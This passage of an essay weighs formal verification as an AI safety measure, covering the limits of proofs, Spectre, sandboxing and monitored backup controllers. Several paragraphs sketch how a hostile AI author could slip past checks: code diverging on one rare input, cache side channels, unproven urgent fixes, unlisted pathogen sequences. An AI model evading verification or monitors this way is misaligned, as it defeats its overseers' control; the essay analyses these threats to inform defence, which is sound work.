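The strongest criticism of guaranteed safe AI concerns harm outside the computer. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, compares the approach with the models structural engineers use to estimate the forces on a bridge. Those models give useful tolerances, but proponents of guaranteed safe AI hope for much stronger proofs about a much more complicated world. A proof's conclusion holds in the world only as far as its symbols describe the world correctly.

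Dickson discusses a machine that makes DNA to order and should never make a sequence that harms people. Proving a given sequence harmless would require a more detailed model of how it could act in a human body than biology can supply. One reply to Dickson called this example a straw man, and Omohundro has likewise complained that people get the intended implication backwards. The proposal starts from rules that people already have. It is not a claim that formal methods will "magically find the rules" for any safety property someone might want.

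On this reading, biologists would list dangerous sequences, and engineers would prove that the machine checks every order against the list and refuses any match. That proof is feasible, and a machine that can't skip the check is better than one that can. But the proof rules out only the listed sequences. An AI system that designs a new pathogen could order a sequence that isn't on the list, and the machine would make it without breaking any rule. Omohundro's reply therefore keeps the approach workable, but with a weaker guarantee than "provably safe" suggests.

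Social harms are even harder to specify. A program can be proved to sort news posts by any given score, but nobody has a formula for whether a ranking makes readers more hostile to one another. People also disagree about which risks are acceptable. Ammann treats this as an open problem and wants methods that let the people affected deliberate about the specification. Better proof tools can't settle these questions, and the harder the questions are, the more an AI system that drafts the specification can influence the outcome.

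A software specification can at least define some harms exactly. For example, "this program never reads another program's memory" is a statement about addresses, and violating it is itself a security failure. Someone still has to think of including this requirement, and specifications often turn out to be too weak, but writing it doesn't require a theory of biology or society that we lack.

### The machine and its surroundings

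A model of a computer leaves things out. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in processors that guess which instructions come next and execute them early. The processor discards the results of a wrong guess, but traces remain in its cache, and another program can work out secret data by timing its own memory accesses. A model that contains only registers and memory has no cache or clock, so a proof can correctly show that one program never reads another's data in the model even though the real processor leaks it.

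The model of the processor only has to be accurate about the program that actually runs. An honest author's program probably doesn't depend on obscure features of the processor, but a hostile AI system could deliberately write one that does. So a model that has worked well for years on ordinary software may be inadequate here.

Still, there is good evidence that verified software can withstand attack. Ammann points to HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which professional attackers tried to break into vehicles running verified components such as the seL4 kernel. The components held up under sustained attacks, including on a manned helicopter. However, the attackers were human, and experts had written the verified code in good faith. The tests therefore do not show that a hostile author would have found it hard to leave a way in.

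Ammann also wants monitors that compare what a system observes with what its model predicts, and raise an alarm when the two differ. This can catch a wrong assumption about temperature or network traffic. It wouldn't catch a leak through the cache, because nothing the monitor observes would look unusual.

### Running only the code that was proved

The proved program and the running program are often different pieces of software. Fonseca describes Cedar, Amazon's language for specifying who may access what. Its developers verified a reference implementation, first in Dafny and later in Lean, but the version in production was written in Rust. They considered deploying code generated from Lean but decided against it, partly because few developers know Lean and debugging could mean reading generated C code. The evidence that the two versions agreed came from testing.

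Testing the production version against the reference version is reasonable when a company trusts its own engineers. An AI system that wrote the production version could make it differ from the reference version on one input in 2^100, which random tests will never hit. Even a perfect proof about the reference version would then not show that the production version is correct. Proving theorems about the machine code itself, as Leip and others do, avoids this problem because the user can check the same file that the computer runs.

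The computer also has to keep running that file. A user can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the verified program and set the machine to run only that program, but the software that enforces this rule has to be trustworthy too. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed building the check into tamper-resistant hardware. Ammann raises the related difficulty that an organisation receiving a proof from another needs good reason to believe the proof is about the system in question. Anyone can recheck a proof about a file, but confirming that a supplier is running that file requires evidence about the supplier's data centre.

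Updates make this harder, since each new version needs its own proof. If urgent fixes can skip the proof, an AI system that writes fixes can use them to get unproven code into use.

### The AI system that wrote the program

A proof that a program is correct is not evidence that the AI system that wrote it has good intentions. An agent could have a record of a thousand correct programs only because the checker rejected everything else. The proof also doesn't cover what the agent did while working. An agent that can run commands might copy files or attack another computer before it submits anything.

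Such an agent needs containment software, which people can verify. Fonseca reports that the company Theorem proved isolation properties of a sandbox built on the xv6 kernel. A sandbox suits vericoding because its purpose is fairly easy to state: programs inside it can't affect anything outside except through permitted channels. One AI system could even write the sandbox that confines another, as long as people control the sandbox's specification and the checks.

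Proving things about the behaviour of a neural network is much harder. Computer scientists often cite the halting problem, which is that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Similar limits apply to most other questions about what programs do. Omohundro responds that people need to design systems so that their safety can be verified. Vericoding does this automatically, because the user rejects any program that the AI system can't prove correct. The only downside is that some good programs are rejected too.

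Nobody designed large language models to be verifiable in this way. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published a proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and concluded that the proof supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems for security. Continuous monitoring and updating provide a different kind of assurance from a proof that someone checks once before use.

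Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to get around the problem by using AI to work out which algorithm a network has learned, then rewriting the algorithm as ordinary code that people can verify. Tegmark's group tried this in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), where a system turned small trained networks into Python programs. It succeeded on 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers. Short programs can do these tasks, but no one knows whether any of what a language model does in conversation can be done by a program short enough to verify.

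Researchers can already prove limited properties of some networks. Suppose a neural network controls a machine whose state is *x*, and let F(x) be the state one moment later. A barrier function B assigns a number to each state so that

- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state,
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state, and
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(F(x)) ≤ 0.

The machine then never reaches an unsafe state. The condition B(x) ≤ 0 is in effect a loop invariant, and as with other invariants, finding a suitable B is much harder than checking one. Ammann wants AI systems to find B. But the method needs an accurate F and a definition of the unsafe states. Both may be available for a power converter's controller, but nobody can write down either for a language model that advises people.

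*Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a keynote abstract from the programming languages conference PLDI, is more optimistic. It presents methods that certify properties of language models and agents, such as the risk of catastrophic conversations, and reports that these guarantees generalise better than benchmarks or deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers. Such guarantees typically put an upper limit on how often something goes wrong over a defined range of prompts. That is useful, but it gives little protection against a model that behaves well until one particular occasion.

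The network itself may not need a proof. In one design that Ammann describes, a main controller, which may be a neural network, works alongside a monitor and a backup controller. If the main controller is about to take the system outside the states that the backup can handle, the monitor switches control to the backup. The proof has to cover the monitor, the backup and the handover, but it needs no assumptions about how the network behaves. This is the same argument as for vericoding, applied to actions instead of code, and it again works only where people can define the dangerous states.

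### Where the argument is strongest

The argument works best for security-critical software whose interface, the way other programs use it, seldom changes. Such software often has a published standard or an existing specification, the harm can be described in terms of memory or messages, and one proof can serve many users for a long time. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* names memory isolation, access control and cryptographic boundaries as targets. Galois sells verification and so has an interest in recommending it, but these targets fit the argument's premises better than almost any others would. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory errors, which a specification can rule out without describing what the program is for.

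Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has called for verifying compilers, kernels and chips. Almost all other software depends on these, and what each should do is unusually well defined. A mistake in one of them can also invalidate proofs about the software that depends on it, so verifying them supports the premise that the machine behaves as those proofs assume.

Attackers can use AI too, which makes the work more urgent. Galois reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month with the help of Claude Mythos and other models, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Defenders have to find every such bug, because an attacker needs only one. A proof helps by ruling out all bugs of a given kind at once.

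Several projects apply this to the computers that run AI. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes Keystone, an ARIA-funded project by researchers at Imperial College London, EPFL and elsewhere, which uses AI to build verified software for serving language models. When several customers' queries share one graphics processor, a fault could expose one customer's data to another or stop the service for everyone. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes buildings that could protect trained models from the most capable states. The design divides the system into parts, uses hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and uses formal methods only for small components with few features. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software.

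*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. One reason it gives for verification is that AI agents may act in ways people can't fully monitor. The ranking suggests that the agenda's contributors regard verification as one defence among many. That view fits the limits of verification, since a verified server can keep a model's weights from being stolen through a memory error but can't stop an employee with legitimate access from copying them.

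Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimated that the effort of a proof grows with the square of the program's length. If a project with L lines took P person-years, one with *n* lines would take

P · (n / L)².

seL4 has about 10,000 lines and took 20 person-years. On that basis, a program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years, or 200 if AI made the work ten times faster. The essay predicted a speed-up of three to ten times over the next few years and advised most projects to stay well below 500,000 lines.

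Results from 2026 exceeded at least the expected speed-up. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person used AI to build and verify a stack, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, in five weeks using ordinary consumer subscriptions. The strength of the verification varied by layer. The person was also a specialist in formal methods, so others may not manage the same. Anthropic and Theorem's no-crash proofs for 123 libraries also suggest that the old estimate was too pessimistic, at least for a property this limited.

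Adoption may now be the bigger problem. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that protects web traffic, yet most software still uses the unverified OpenSSL. One reason is that programs call the two libraries differently, so switching means rewriting the programs. Firefox did adopt code from HACL*, a verified cryptography library, but the style of the generated code was an obstacle. AI can help with both problems by writing a verified replacement that accepts the same calls as the old library, provided the specification covers those calls.
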